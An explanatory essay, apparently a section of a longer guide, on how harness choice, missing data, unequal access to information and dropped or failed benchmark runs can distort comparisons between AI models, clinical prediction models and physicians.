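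GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and harnesses may matter less for newer ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores that suggest this. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But different teams produced these scores, and the narrower range combines two versions of Opus.

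Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. Before collecting data, he registered a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but it was wrong. The largest difference between harnesses, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks.

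The 28-point difference needs some caution because Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode and the simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two. It also excludes runs affected by a software bug. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects when it tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. The differences in score are larger than these percentages suggest. If the models solve about half of the tasks, 0.3% of the variation corresponds to a typical difference of nearly 3 points between harnesses, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. One of the models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

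The harness had a larger effect on cost in that test. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A vendor could therefore choose a harness that barely changes a rival's score but doubles its apparent cost.

No single correction for the harness will work on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, but 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Small tests can also make harness effects look dramatic. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the harness lowered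 GPT-4o's score by 27 points, or 4 of the 15 tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The two well-known scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in more than the harness. The 62.7% comes from the model's maximum effort setting and the 99.9% from a lower one, called "high". ARC Prize has published every combination:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
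|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effort setting hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter, the harness that preserves the model's reasoning, but changes it by up to 45 points in the standard harness. At equal effort, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points, depending on the setting, so readers can't convert an adapter score to a standard-harness score by subtracting a fixed number.

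The higher scores didn't come from spending more money, since at maximum effort the run with the adapter cost $17,332 and the standard run cost $26,098. On games the model solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter across all effort settings. A model that loses its earlier reasoning presumably has to work much of it out again.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which still gives each model all the information it needs. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled.

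Choosing the right harness is even harder when the baseline is a group of people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is arguably the fairer harness for comparing a model with them. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. ARC Prize advises treating those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

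### What should "equal" mean?

One way to treat the baseline equally is to test every model under an identical protocol, so that a difference in harness or budget can't directly explain a gap in scores. Other people can repeat the test, and a vendor can't gain an advantage by spending an extra month tuning its own entry. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models partly because adapting the harness to each model risks fitting it to the test.

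However, a shared protocol may suit one model better than another, as in the reversal between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with the HyperConnections method. Their shared code could support only part of it, so its poor result is weak evidence against the full version.

The alternative is to spend equal effort tuning each system and run each at its best. This is closer to what customers want to know, because they usually buy a model together with its tools. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The lower number is of little use to a company deciding whether to subscribe to Claude Code.

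But it is hard to tell when a model is "at its best". Narang and colleagues gave up on the Universal Transformer after 25 attempts, and nobody knows whether more would have helped. Equal effort is also hard, because vendors know their own models best. Even independent evaluators don't always manage it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in one study and less on the others, according to Starace.

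The choice between the two should depend on the wording of the claim. A claim that "our model is better" should be tested under an identical protocol, preferably repeated in several harnesses, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends, while "our product is better" should be tested with each product at its best and the tuning effort stated for both sides. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the model can solve these games when it keeps its reasoning. Measuring its margin over a rival would require running the rival with its own provider's memory features too.

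### Comparisons by people with nothing to promote

Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, argue that people who have just invented a method are badly placed to compare it with others, even if they are honest. When a programming error makes a rival method's results slightly disappointing, the inventors tend to accept them, but they look for the bug when their own method disappoints. They have also usually improved their method by trial and error on the same data they later use for the comparison.

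The two statisticians point to research on predicting disease from gene activity. Over twelve years, hundreds of articles introduced new classification methods, and almost all claimed that the new method beat existing ones. They say medicine would require large trials to follow the small early ones run to show that a new treatment is promising.

"A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences" sets three conditions for a neutral study. Its main purpose must be the comparison, its authors must be reasonably impartial, and they must choose the methods, data and scoring criteria for good reasons. The authors also need experience. Ideally, they have used several of the competing methods in practice and didn't recently invent one of them.

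McGreivy and Hakim meet the first condition easily but the second less clearly, because Hakim has published work on the type of solver they used for several of their stronger baselines. But someone without that expertise might not have found such strong baselines. McGreivy and Hakim have released their code, so a sceptical reader can check the results.

Ignoring the vendor's own column in a benchmark table may not leave a neutral comparison. In an OpenAI table, for example, a reader could compare only the Anthropic and Google models, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to favour either. Boulesteix and Eugster considered the same shortcut for research papers and advised caution. A paper's authors probably gave all the competing methods less attention than their own, and some methods suffer more from neglect than others.

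Neutral studies also have weaknesses. Many test too few datasets, often no more than 10 to 15, although results vary a lot between datasets. They also apply every method in a standardized way, whereas a specialist would adapt each one to the problem. Two careful neutral studies can therefore disagree, and Boulesteix and Eugster suggest combining the results of many, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

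## Experiments that change only the missing data or the access to information

Two systems can have the same tuning, budget and scoring rule but different information. A medical model may have a blood test result for one patient but not for the next, and an AI system may search a database that the doctors it competes with can't open. Evaluators can measure how much this affects the results by changing only the information.

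### Why a value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Body weight in a clinic's records can illustrate all of them:

- *Missing completely at random*: the clinic's scale breaks on a few days. Whether a patient's weight is missing has nothing to do with the patient.
- *Missing at random*: nurses often skip weighing patients over 80, and the records include everyone's age. Heavy and light patients of the same age are equally likely to have a blank. The name is unfortunate, since the blanks are clearly not random overall.
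- *Missing not at random*: heavier patients are more likely to keep their weight to themselves, so the chance of a blank depends on the missing number itself. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, give this example.

Someone who has only the records usually can't tell which mechanism produced the blanks, because they would need the missing weights to do so. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) points out that the mechanism in real data is generally unknown, and that benchmarks tend to reuse the same simple mechanisms.

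### The usual treatments

Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a model that predicts who will develop dementia. They used data from UK Biobank, a study that has followed about 500,000 British volunteers for a median of 16.6 years. They considered most of the common treatments for missing values. Treatments that fill in the blanks are called *imputation*.

| Treatment | What happens to a blank | Main drawback |
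|---|---|---|
| Dropping incomplete cases | The evaluator removes the whole patient | The remaining patients may be unusual |
| Constant filling | The average or most common value goes in | A flexible model can recognise the repeated value and learn from the blank |
| Random filling | A value from a randomly chosen other patient goes in | The value carries no information about this patient |
| Model-based filling | Another model estimates the value from the patient's other data | The estimate can reflect who gets measured as well as who is ill |
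| Native handling | The prediction model accepts the blank as it is | The model can use the blank itself as a predictor |

Models built from decision trees commonly handle missing values natively. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether a liver enzyme is above a certain level, and the software has a rule for where to send patients without a value. CatBoost, the tree software behind the new dementia model, can treat a blank as lower than any recorded value, so the tree can separate patients with blanks from everyone else.

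Dropping incomplete cases would have removed more than half of the participants, because only 49.4% had a value for all 38 of the model's predictors. Those with complete data were younger, better educated and less deprived than the rest, and 1.76% of them developed dementia, compared with 2.77% of the others. Dementia would be easier to predict among them in some ways and harder in others, so a model's score on this group alone would not be comparable to its score on the full group.

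Researchers also have to work out which values are really missing. UK Biobank records the time people take to finish a memory game, and a time of 0 means that they didn't finish it. If the zeros were left unchanged, a model would treat those people as the fastest players. A blank for the mother's age at death usually means that she was still alive, so filling it with a random age would record her as dead. Kavaklı and Tek treated the zeros as missing and used a special value for mothers who were still alive.

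### Learning from a test that nobody ordered

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. Doctors order a blood test when they suspect the disease, which they do for 80 of the 100 ill patients and 180 of the 900 others. Of the 260 tested patients, 31% are ill, compared with under 3% of the 740 untested patients.

A model whose only input is whether a test result exists, not what the result is, would have an AUROC of 0.80. It would look useful, although its predictions would only reflect what the doctors already suspected. At a hospital that tests everyone, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

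Statisticians call this *informative missingness*. It disappears if the chance of a blank depends only on data the model already has. Bayes' rule then gives the same prediction with or without information about which values are blank, as Ferrini and colleagues show. For example, if doctors ordered the test purely by age, information about which tests are missing would not improve the predictions of a model that already includes everyone's age.

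A model can legitimately use the fact that a test is missing if the hospital will keep ordering tests in the same way, because that information will still be available when the model is in use. It becomes a problem when a vendor develops a model at one hospital and sells it to another, or presents its score as evidence that the blood test itself predicts the disease.

The same leak can occur in a test of language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnosis benchmark built at Microsoft from published medical cases. A doctor or AI asks for examination findings and test results, and a language model called the Gatekeeper answers from the case file. In early trials, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the published case did not mention a test, which was a clue that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers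 therefore had the Gatekeeper generate a plausible result instead. A panel of physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

### The dementia study's two baseline scores

Kavaklı and Tek didn't want their model to learn from which values were missing, so they filled them in randomly. They applied the same rule to five older dementia risk scores, then tested their model and the older scores on 50,041 held-out people, 1,138 of whom developed dementia. The strongest older score, UKB-DRP, is a tree model that normally handles missing values itself, and they also tested it that way.

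| Model | Random filling: average precision | Random filling: AUROC | Native handling: average precision | Native handling: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-DESC (new model) | 0.138 | 0.853 | not reported | not reported |
| UKB-DRP (baseline) | 0.118 | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.847 |

*Average precision* is informative when a disease is rare. To calculate it, researchers rank everyone by predicted risk. For each person who developed dementia, they find the share of people ranked at or above that person who developed it, then average those shares. A model that guesses would score about 0.023 here, the proportion of people who developed dementia. Using age alone gives an average precision of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.799.

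With random filling for both models, the new model leads by 0.020 in average precision and 0.012 in AUROC. Against the baseline's native scores, its lead falls by about half, to 0.011 and 0.006. The 95% interval for the larger lead in average precision runs from 0.008 to 0.033. An interval of the same width around 0.011 would include zero, so the smaller lead may not be distinguishable from chance.

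The smaller margin isn't a fair comparison either, because only the baseline could learn from missing values. Kavaklı and Tek refitted their own model with native handling of missing values, but they used it to check whether the same predictors still mattered most. They report that the ranking changed little at the top and bottom, but give no accuracy score. Their model might well have improved too, since all 37 of its incomplete predictors were missing more often in people who later developed dementia.

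Using one rule for missing data across all the models makes sense because the older scores' published results aren't comparable. They came from studies with different groups of people, definitions of dementia and treatments of missing data. One of the older scores, UKBDRS, normally excludes people with missing data. About 18% of participants had no result for the important gene APOE, so the version of UKBDRS that uses it would have been tested on a smaller and possibly unusual group. Filling in the missing values at random allowed every model to score the same people using the same filled-in values.

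But applying the same rule for missing data to every model can favour the model whose developers chose the rule. Kavaklı and Tek repeated their predictor selection with ten different random fillings of the missing data and kept the predictors selected at least eight times. Their model's predictors had therefore proved useful under random filling, while the developers of the older scores had no chance to select theirs this way. Kavaklı and Tek acknowledge that random filling may lower the older scores' results, and they advise against attributing the whole difference to the design of the models.

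Blanks may also be useful to a dementia model. Among people who later developed dementia, 10.2% had no completion time for the second round of the memory game, against 3.8% of the others. Failing to finish the game could be an early symptom that a doctor would want to know about. Blanks in the blood results were less strongly linked to dementia and may have more to do with how UK Biobank collected and processed samples. Kavaklı and Tek couldn't reliably separate the two kinds, so they hid both from the model. That is a cautious choice for a model meant to work elsewhere, but it probably removes some useful information about dementia.

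### When the pattern of gaps changes the winner

In the dementia study, the new model stayed ahead whichever way the baseline was treated. Experiments that deliberately remove values show that the models' ranking can also change.

Ferrini and colleagues tested ten methods for graph neural networks, which learn from linked items such as patients with similar records. They hid values in five ways and, for each, scored every method's accuracy over increasing amounts of missing data. On an artificial dataset, a method called GOODIE came first, with 0.77, when every value was equally likely to be hidden, but last, with 0.59, when the values most useful for identifying the right answer were more likely to be hidden. On real data from 555 patients, the same change lowered GOODIE's score from 0.75 to 0.47.

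They recommend a very simple alternative, which fills each blank with a placeholder and gives the model an extra column of zeros and ones that marks the blanks. This method scored 0.75 and 0.76 on the artificial dataset and 0.79 and 0.81 on the patient data. It deliberately gives the model the information that Kavaklı and Tek tried to hide. That could have made it unreliable when the pattern of blanks changes between training and use, but it still compared well with the other methods when Ferrini and colleagues tested this.

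The change in the pattern of missing values hurt most methods. They usually did worse with 25% of the test values missing at random than with 50% missing in the same way as during training, so a test with fewer gaps isn't necessarily easier.

Some benchmarks can't show how well a model handles missing data. In three datasets that researchers often use to test this, 90% to 99% of the entries are zeros, so hiding entries mostly hides zeros. All the methods kept high scores on these datasets until roughly 85% to 90% of the data was missing. A vendor could truthfully report that its model scores well on such a dataset with half of its inputs missing, but nearly every other vendor could report the same.

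The amount of missing data also matters. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) develops a method that learns to fill in missing values and make predictions at the same time, and compares it with five standard filling methods on up to 36 datasets, using different amounts of missing data in training and testing.

| Missing in training | Missing in test | New method's accuracy minus the best standard method's | Cases the new method won |
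|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

A vendor that published only the fifth row could advertise a gain of 14 points, and a competitor could cite the first row in response. When training and test data had the same kind and amount of gaps, the new method kept 89.3% of the accuracy possible with complete data, compared with 89.0% for filling each blank with the column's average.

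If anything, the comparison slightly favors the baseline. Salvador and colleagues picked the best standard method for each case after seeing the test results, which gave the baseline five chances to score well by luck. This may explain part of the new method's small losses, but not its large gains.

They also found that how accurately a method fills in missing data is a poor guide to how accurately it predicts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in one set of experiments and 0.32 in another, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the methods in the same order. If a vendor reports that its model reconstructs missing sensor readings better than a rival's, buyers who want a diagnosis still need to see the diagnostic scores.

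*Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) reports no substantial differences in performance between 10%, 20% and 30% missing data, or between data missing completely at random and missing at random. This is compatible with the other experiments, where the biggest changes came when at least half of the test data was missing or when values were missing not at random. A vendor that tests only with small amounts of randomly missing data may see a stable ranking and wrongly expect it to hold in a clinic.

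For measurements over time, the length of the gaps matters too. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues, 2025) compared filling methods on 33 datasets from areas such as energy, climate and traffic. Drawing a straight line between the nearest known values was highly competitive when single readings were missing, even with 50% to 70% of them gone, but it fell far behind the best models when whole days were missing. A watch left on its charger overnight also produces a long gap, so a test with scattered gaps is weak evidence about wearable health models such as LSM-2 and SensorFM.

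### Extra data for one side

Le Naour and colleagues also tested how an additional source of information affects a model's errors. They removed two whole days from records of French wind-power production and used two models, TabPFN-TS and MoTM, to fill them in, with and without data on wind speed. Adding wind speed reduced the average error from 0.470 to 0.275 for TabPFN-TS and from 0.600 to 0.335 for MoTM.

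TabPFN-TS wins both fair comparisons. But if only MoTM had wind speed data, it would appear to win, with an error of 0.335 against 0.470 for TabPFN-TS. Even a simple formula using only wind speed had an error of 0.321, so MoTM's apparent win would mostly reflect the value of weather data. The researchers had little reason to favour TabPFN-TS, since three of them had helped develop MoTM.

Extra information doesn't always help much. For national electricity demand, adding temperature lowered TabPFN-TS's error only from 0.146 to 0.143. Unequal access to information is therefore a reason to rerun the comparison.

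For language models, the extra information is often an image or a tool. Suppose a benchmark has 850 text questions and 150 questions with images. Model A, which can read images, answers 40% of the text questions and 20% of the image questions correctly, or 37% overall. Model B can't read images, so its vendor reports only its score on the text questions, which is 39%. A table with 39% for B and 37% for A would wrongly rank B first, because A scored higher on the questions that both could attempt. If the vendor instead counted the image questions as failures, B would score 33%. That would be a fair figure for a customer whose work includes images, but a poor measure of how well B handles text.

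Tools can also raise a model's score. A search engine can supply facts that the model doesn't know, and a code interpreter can do its arithmetic. If the benchmark's answers are online, a search can find those too, and the score may then partly measure how well the model looks them up. Because tools can help one model much more than another, as in Alibaba's video tests, a fair comparison of two models needs each model's score both with and without the tools.

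### Microsoft's comparison with physicians

The headline system in Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark is MAI-DxO, software that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. Nori and colleagues used it mainly with OpenAI's o3 and report that it was four times as accurate as generalist physicians. The 304 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them for difficulty and teaching value.

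| | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | A summary of two or three sentences | The same |
| Further information | Questions and tests through the Gatekeeper, without a limit | The same Gatekeeper; some versions had a budget |
| Search engines and other outside resources | Forbidden | None described |
| Second opinions | None | Five simulated roles; the most accurate version combined several panels |
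| Cases | The 56 most recent | All 304 in the headline figures |

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly. Their tests and visits cost an estimated $2,963 per case. The best physician reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at about $2,400 per case, and its most accurate version scored 85.5% at $7,184.

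Most of the gap came from o3 itself. With a minimal prompt and no simulated panel, o3 scored 78.6%, and its tests cost $7,850. The version of MAI-DxO without a budget scored 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, but it cut the cost of tests to $4,735. The different sets of cases don't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

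The ban on outside resources is harder to assess. The researchers imposed it because the cases are online, so a physician with a search engine might have found the answer. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the study was meant to measure the physicians' own ability.

Both reasons are sensible, but the ban probably disadvantaged the physicians more, even though it applied equally to both sides. A language model can still use what it learned from the huge amount of medical text in its training. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues say much of this themselves, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams.

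The result is good evidence that o3 beats generalists on very difficult cases when the generalists work alone and from memory. It doesn't measure how far AI is ahead of doctors in ordinary practice. None of the physicians in the study worked with references, so it is unknown how much the ban lowered their scores. The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. New, unpublished cases would allow a fairer test, because physicians could use their normal references without finding the answers.

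Giving doctors more information can change their scores. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors made a diagnosis, saw the answer of an AI system called AMIE, and could then revise their own. AMIE alone was right in 83% of cases. Fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, went from 78% to 86%, and consultants from 83% to 87%. Residents, who are more junior, went from 90% to 89%. The fellows scored below AMIE when they worked alone and above it with its help, but both gaps are within the margin of error. The doctors also got a second look at each case, which may explain some of the improvement.

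Other comparisons are openly unequal. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compares nine clinicians with an AI system on 110 cases of rare disease. Both received the same health records. The AI system combined its language model with a component that retrieves medical knowledge, but the clinicians could not use references or tools. Doctors would especially want to look things up when a disease is rare. A fairer design would give the clinicians a reference library, or also test the language model without retrieval.

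### Two checks

For missing inputs, the evaluator should score every system on the same cases using two ways of handling blanks, such as each system's native method and random filling. If system A leads system B under both, the treatment of blanks is unlikely to explain its lead. If A leads only with native handling, it may be learning from the blanks, and a buyer should ask whether blanks arise in the same way at their own hospital. If A leads only with random filling, B may have lost information that it would have in real use. At least one of the tests should roughly match the number and pattern of blanks the buyer expects.

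A simple extra run can show how much a model can learn from which values are missing. The evaluator removes every recorded value, keeps only the markers that show which values are missing, and trains a model on those. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the pattern of missing values has little predictive value. In the invented hospital above, the AUROC would be 0.80.

To compare access, the evaluator should list the images, reference material, tools, help from others and time that each system or person had, one per line, as in the table for Microsoft's study. Where these differ, the vendor can rerun the test with equal access or narrow the claim.

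In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), the company behind a system called AI Doctor compared it with GPT-5 on 254 simulated consultations. AI Doctor scored higher on the accuracy of diagnosis and treatment, but GPT-5 had only a basic prompt, a baseline the paper calls "deliberately restricted". The paper concludes that the results do not establish that AI Doctor is generally better than GPT-5.

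## Failed runs, dropped test items and blank table cells

A model can receive every input it needs and still finish a test without a score. Whoever compiles the results table then has to decide how to treat the missing score, and that decision can change which model ranks first.

### Where the gaps come from

Many gaps in benchmark results come from failed runs. A run can fail because of a crash, a server timeout, a refusal or a rate limit on the tester's account, or because the agent uses up its time, money or tokens before it finishes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adjusted the time and computing limits to reduce such failures. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceed the output token limit.

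Faulty test items also cause gaps. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that Epoch leaves out 16 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its servers. Some need network access, for example, and others specify software versions that don't work together.

Evaluators often treat missing results as random, which is reasonable for some causes but not others. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as causes of data missing completely at random. Rate limits may fit that description, but refusals usually don't. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses will mostly be missing answers in biology.

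Evaluators can look for such patterns before dropping anything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard had incomplete results. Before removing them, Kearns checked whether the gaps were related to a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and found no relationship.

### The lowest and highest possible score

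Suppose a benchmark has N items, the vendor scores its model on n of them, and the model gets c right. At worst, the model would have failed all N − n missing items, and at best it would have solved them all. Its score on the full benchmark therefore lies between these bounds:

c/N and (c + N − n)/N

If a vendor scores a model on n of a benchmark's N items and the model solves c of them, the published score is c/n. The score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from c/N, if the model would fail every missing item, to (c + N − n)/N, if it would solve them all. The published score always falls within this range because it assumes the model would solve the missing items at the same rate as the rest. The width of the range is (N − n)/N, the share of items missing, so leaving out 5% of the items makes the full score uncertain by 5 percentage points, whatever the reason for the omission.

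In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A footnote in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that the company omitted 23 of the 500 tasks, so the score covers 477. GPT-5 solved about 357 of those. Its score on all 500 would have been 71.5% if it had failed every omitted task and 76.1% if it had solved every one.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's published score was 0.4 points higher, but GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 omitted tasks to match Opus 4.1 on the full set.

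GPT-5 may well have been able to solve the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out. Epoch AI has its own list of 16 omitted tasks, and at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them. It calculates that leaving out all 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%, although the largest possible change for any model is 3.2 points. OpenAI's list is longer, so the effect on GPT-5 could have been different. There is no sign that OpenAI picked tasks its model had failed. It blamed its own infrastructure, named all 23 tasks and left them out of its older models' scores too.

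The 0.4-point lead meant little in any case, because each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The companies also used different prompts and tools. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had already noted that the OpenAI scores in its table covered only 477 tasks.

OpenAI has dropped SWE-bench Verified, for reasons it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and the testing company Vals AI has archived it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows Claude Opus 5 in first place on 1 September 2026 with 97.0%. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so leaving out 23 tasks could hide all its failures.

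Vendors can sometimes repair faulty tasks instead of dropping them. Anthropic left out 11 tasks when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and corrected defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

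### Four policies, three winners

The bounds work well when a few items are missing from one test, but when a whole score is missing, they run from 0% to 100% and are useless. Anyone who still wants an overall ranking needs a rule for handling the missing score.

beam's *Missing data in benchmark scores*, the documentation for a program that ranks methods from benchmark tables, describes four. The program can refuse to rank, average whatever scores are available, count a gap as the worst possible result, or fill it with the average of the other methods' scores. In this invented example, three models take three tests, and the last three columns give their overall scores under the policies that produce a ranking:

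| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Available scores only | Gap counts as 0 | Gap filled with test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 | – | **77.5** | 51.7 | 64.5 |
| B | – | 72 | 46 | 59.0 | 39.3 | **66.8** |
| C | 80 | 69 | 31 | 60.0 | **60.0** | 60.0 |

Each of the three policies ranks a different model first. A ranks first on available scores because it has no hard-test result to lower its average. C ranks first when gaps count as zero because it is the only model with no gaps. B ranks first when the test average fills the gap because it then gets 82.5 on an easy test it was never run on.

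Comparing the models only on the tests they share changes the ranking. B beats A on the medium test, and both beat C on the two tests they each share with it, even though C wins when gaps count as zero.

If readers average only the available scores, a vendor gains by leaving out hard tests. If they fill each blank cell with the average score on that test, a vendor gains by leaving out any test on which its model would score below average. Counting blanks as zero removes both incentives, but it makes no sense to give a rival's model zero because the vendor never tested it.

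beam refuses to rank by default, so the user has to choose a policy deliberately. That is also the best default for a launch table. A reader can still compare two models on the tests they share, without declaring an overall winner.

### Should a failed run score zero?

If an agent runs for an hour and returns nothing, the customer's task has not been done. Counting that run as a failure brings the score closer to what customers will experience. It also stops a model from improving its score by leaving difficult tasks unfinished.

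Excluding runs that produce no answer can greatly raise a score. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 731 hard software tasks. In one set of runs, with a spending limit of $2, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks. Of its 541 failures, 394 ended without the agent submitting a solution. Excluding those 394 runs would have raised GPT-5's score to about 56%.

But a zero can also reflect an arbitrary limit. With the $2 cap, GPT-5 scored well above Claude Sonnet 4 (25.9% to 17.6%). In the paper's main results, where the only stated limit is 50 turns, Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead (42.7% to 41.8%). The paper gives no other difference in settings. Both results may be correct, but a buyer with a larger budget would want the second.

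A time limit is fair only if it is the same for every agent. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the agent OB-1, which appeared to have taken first place. Its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although the limit for most was five. This gave OB-1 more time on 75 tasks and less on three. Terminal-Bench withdrew the score but said it believed the company had acted in good faith. OB-1 still came first when it was rerun with the correct limits.

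Scoring a failed run as zero is harder to justify when the model didn't cause the failure, such as when the tester's internet connection drops. In some records from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project, empty completions scored zero, and these zeros look the same as those for wrong answers.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE counts a run as a failure if the agent times out or overflows the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. DeepSWE excludes errors by the model's provider or the testing infrastructure. This rule seems sensible, but the line is not always clear, since an agent may time out because its provider's servers were slow.

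If the evaluators excluded ten of a model's 452 attempts, counting all ten as successes would give a score 2.2 points higher than counting them all as failures. That gap is as large as many of the leads in launch tables. Rerunning the ten attempts would be better than excluding them, as long as the evaluators rerun only attempts that failed because of infrastructure problems and do so for every model.

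A refusal is a failure for a customer with a legitimate question, but it is poor evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. A vendor can serve both readers who care about usefulness and readers who care about knowledge by counting refusals as failures in the score and reporting the number of refusals separately.

### SlopBench's 232 missing outputs

A small overall share of missing outputs can hide a large gap for one model. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) measured how often models produce repetitive, formulaic prose. It gave 18 models 112 writing tasks each, with ten attempts per task. This should have produced 20,160 outputs, but 232 (1.15%) were missing.

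All 232 missing outputs are from three models: 140 from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 77 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 15 from Zhipu's GLM 5.2. GPT-5.6 Luna's are all in workplace chat, where 29% of its outputs are missing, including every attempt at six of the 27 tasks.

The numbers in the paper imply that all ten outputs are missing for 21 combinations of model and task, which accounts for 210 of the 232 missing outputs. Unrelated server errors would rarely lose all ten attempts at one task and leave the next task complete, so the cause was probably more systematic. The researchers don't identify it, but they plan to record failed calls in future.

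The researchers left the missing outputs blank and averaged the scores for the outputs they had. They then rescored all the models on only the tasks that every model had completed. The highest- and lowest-scoring models kept their ranks. Seven models in between changed rank, but each stayed within the range that the paper had already given as plausible. The missing outputs therefore had little effect on the overall conclusions, which already treated the middle ranks as uncertain.

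Results for a single kind of writing are less reliable. Muse Spark 1.1 has the best score for essays, but its outputs are missing for five of the 27 essay tasks. If those five tasks usually produce the most formulaic writing, the missing outputs could explain its first place. Roongta and colleagues recommend that future tests either collect the same number of successful outputs from every model or account for missing outputs in the estimate of uncertainty.

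### Ranking models from partial scores

SlopBench is far more complete than the public record as a whole. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Popular models and popular benchmarks account for a disproportionate share of those scores.

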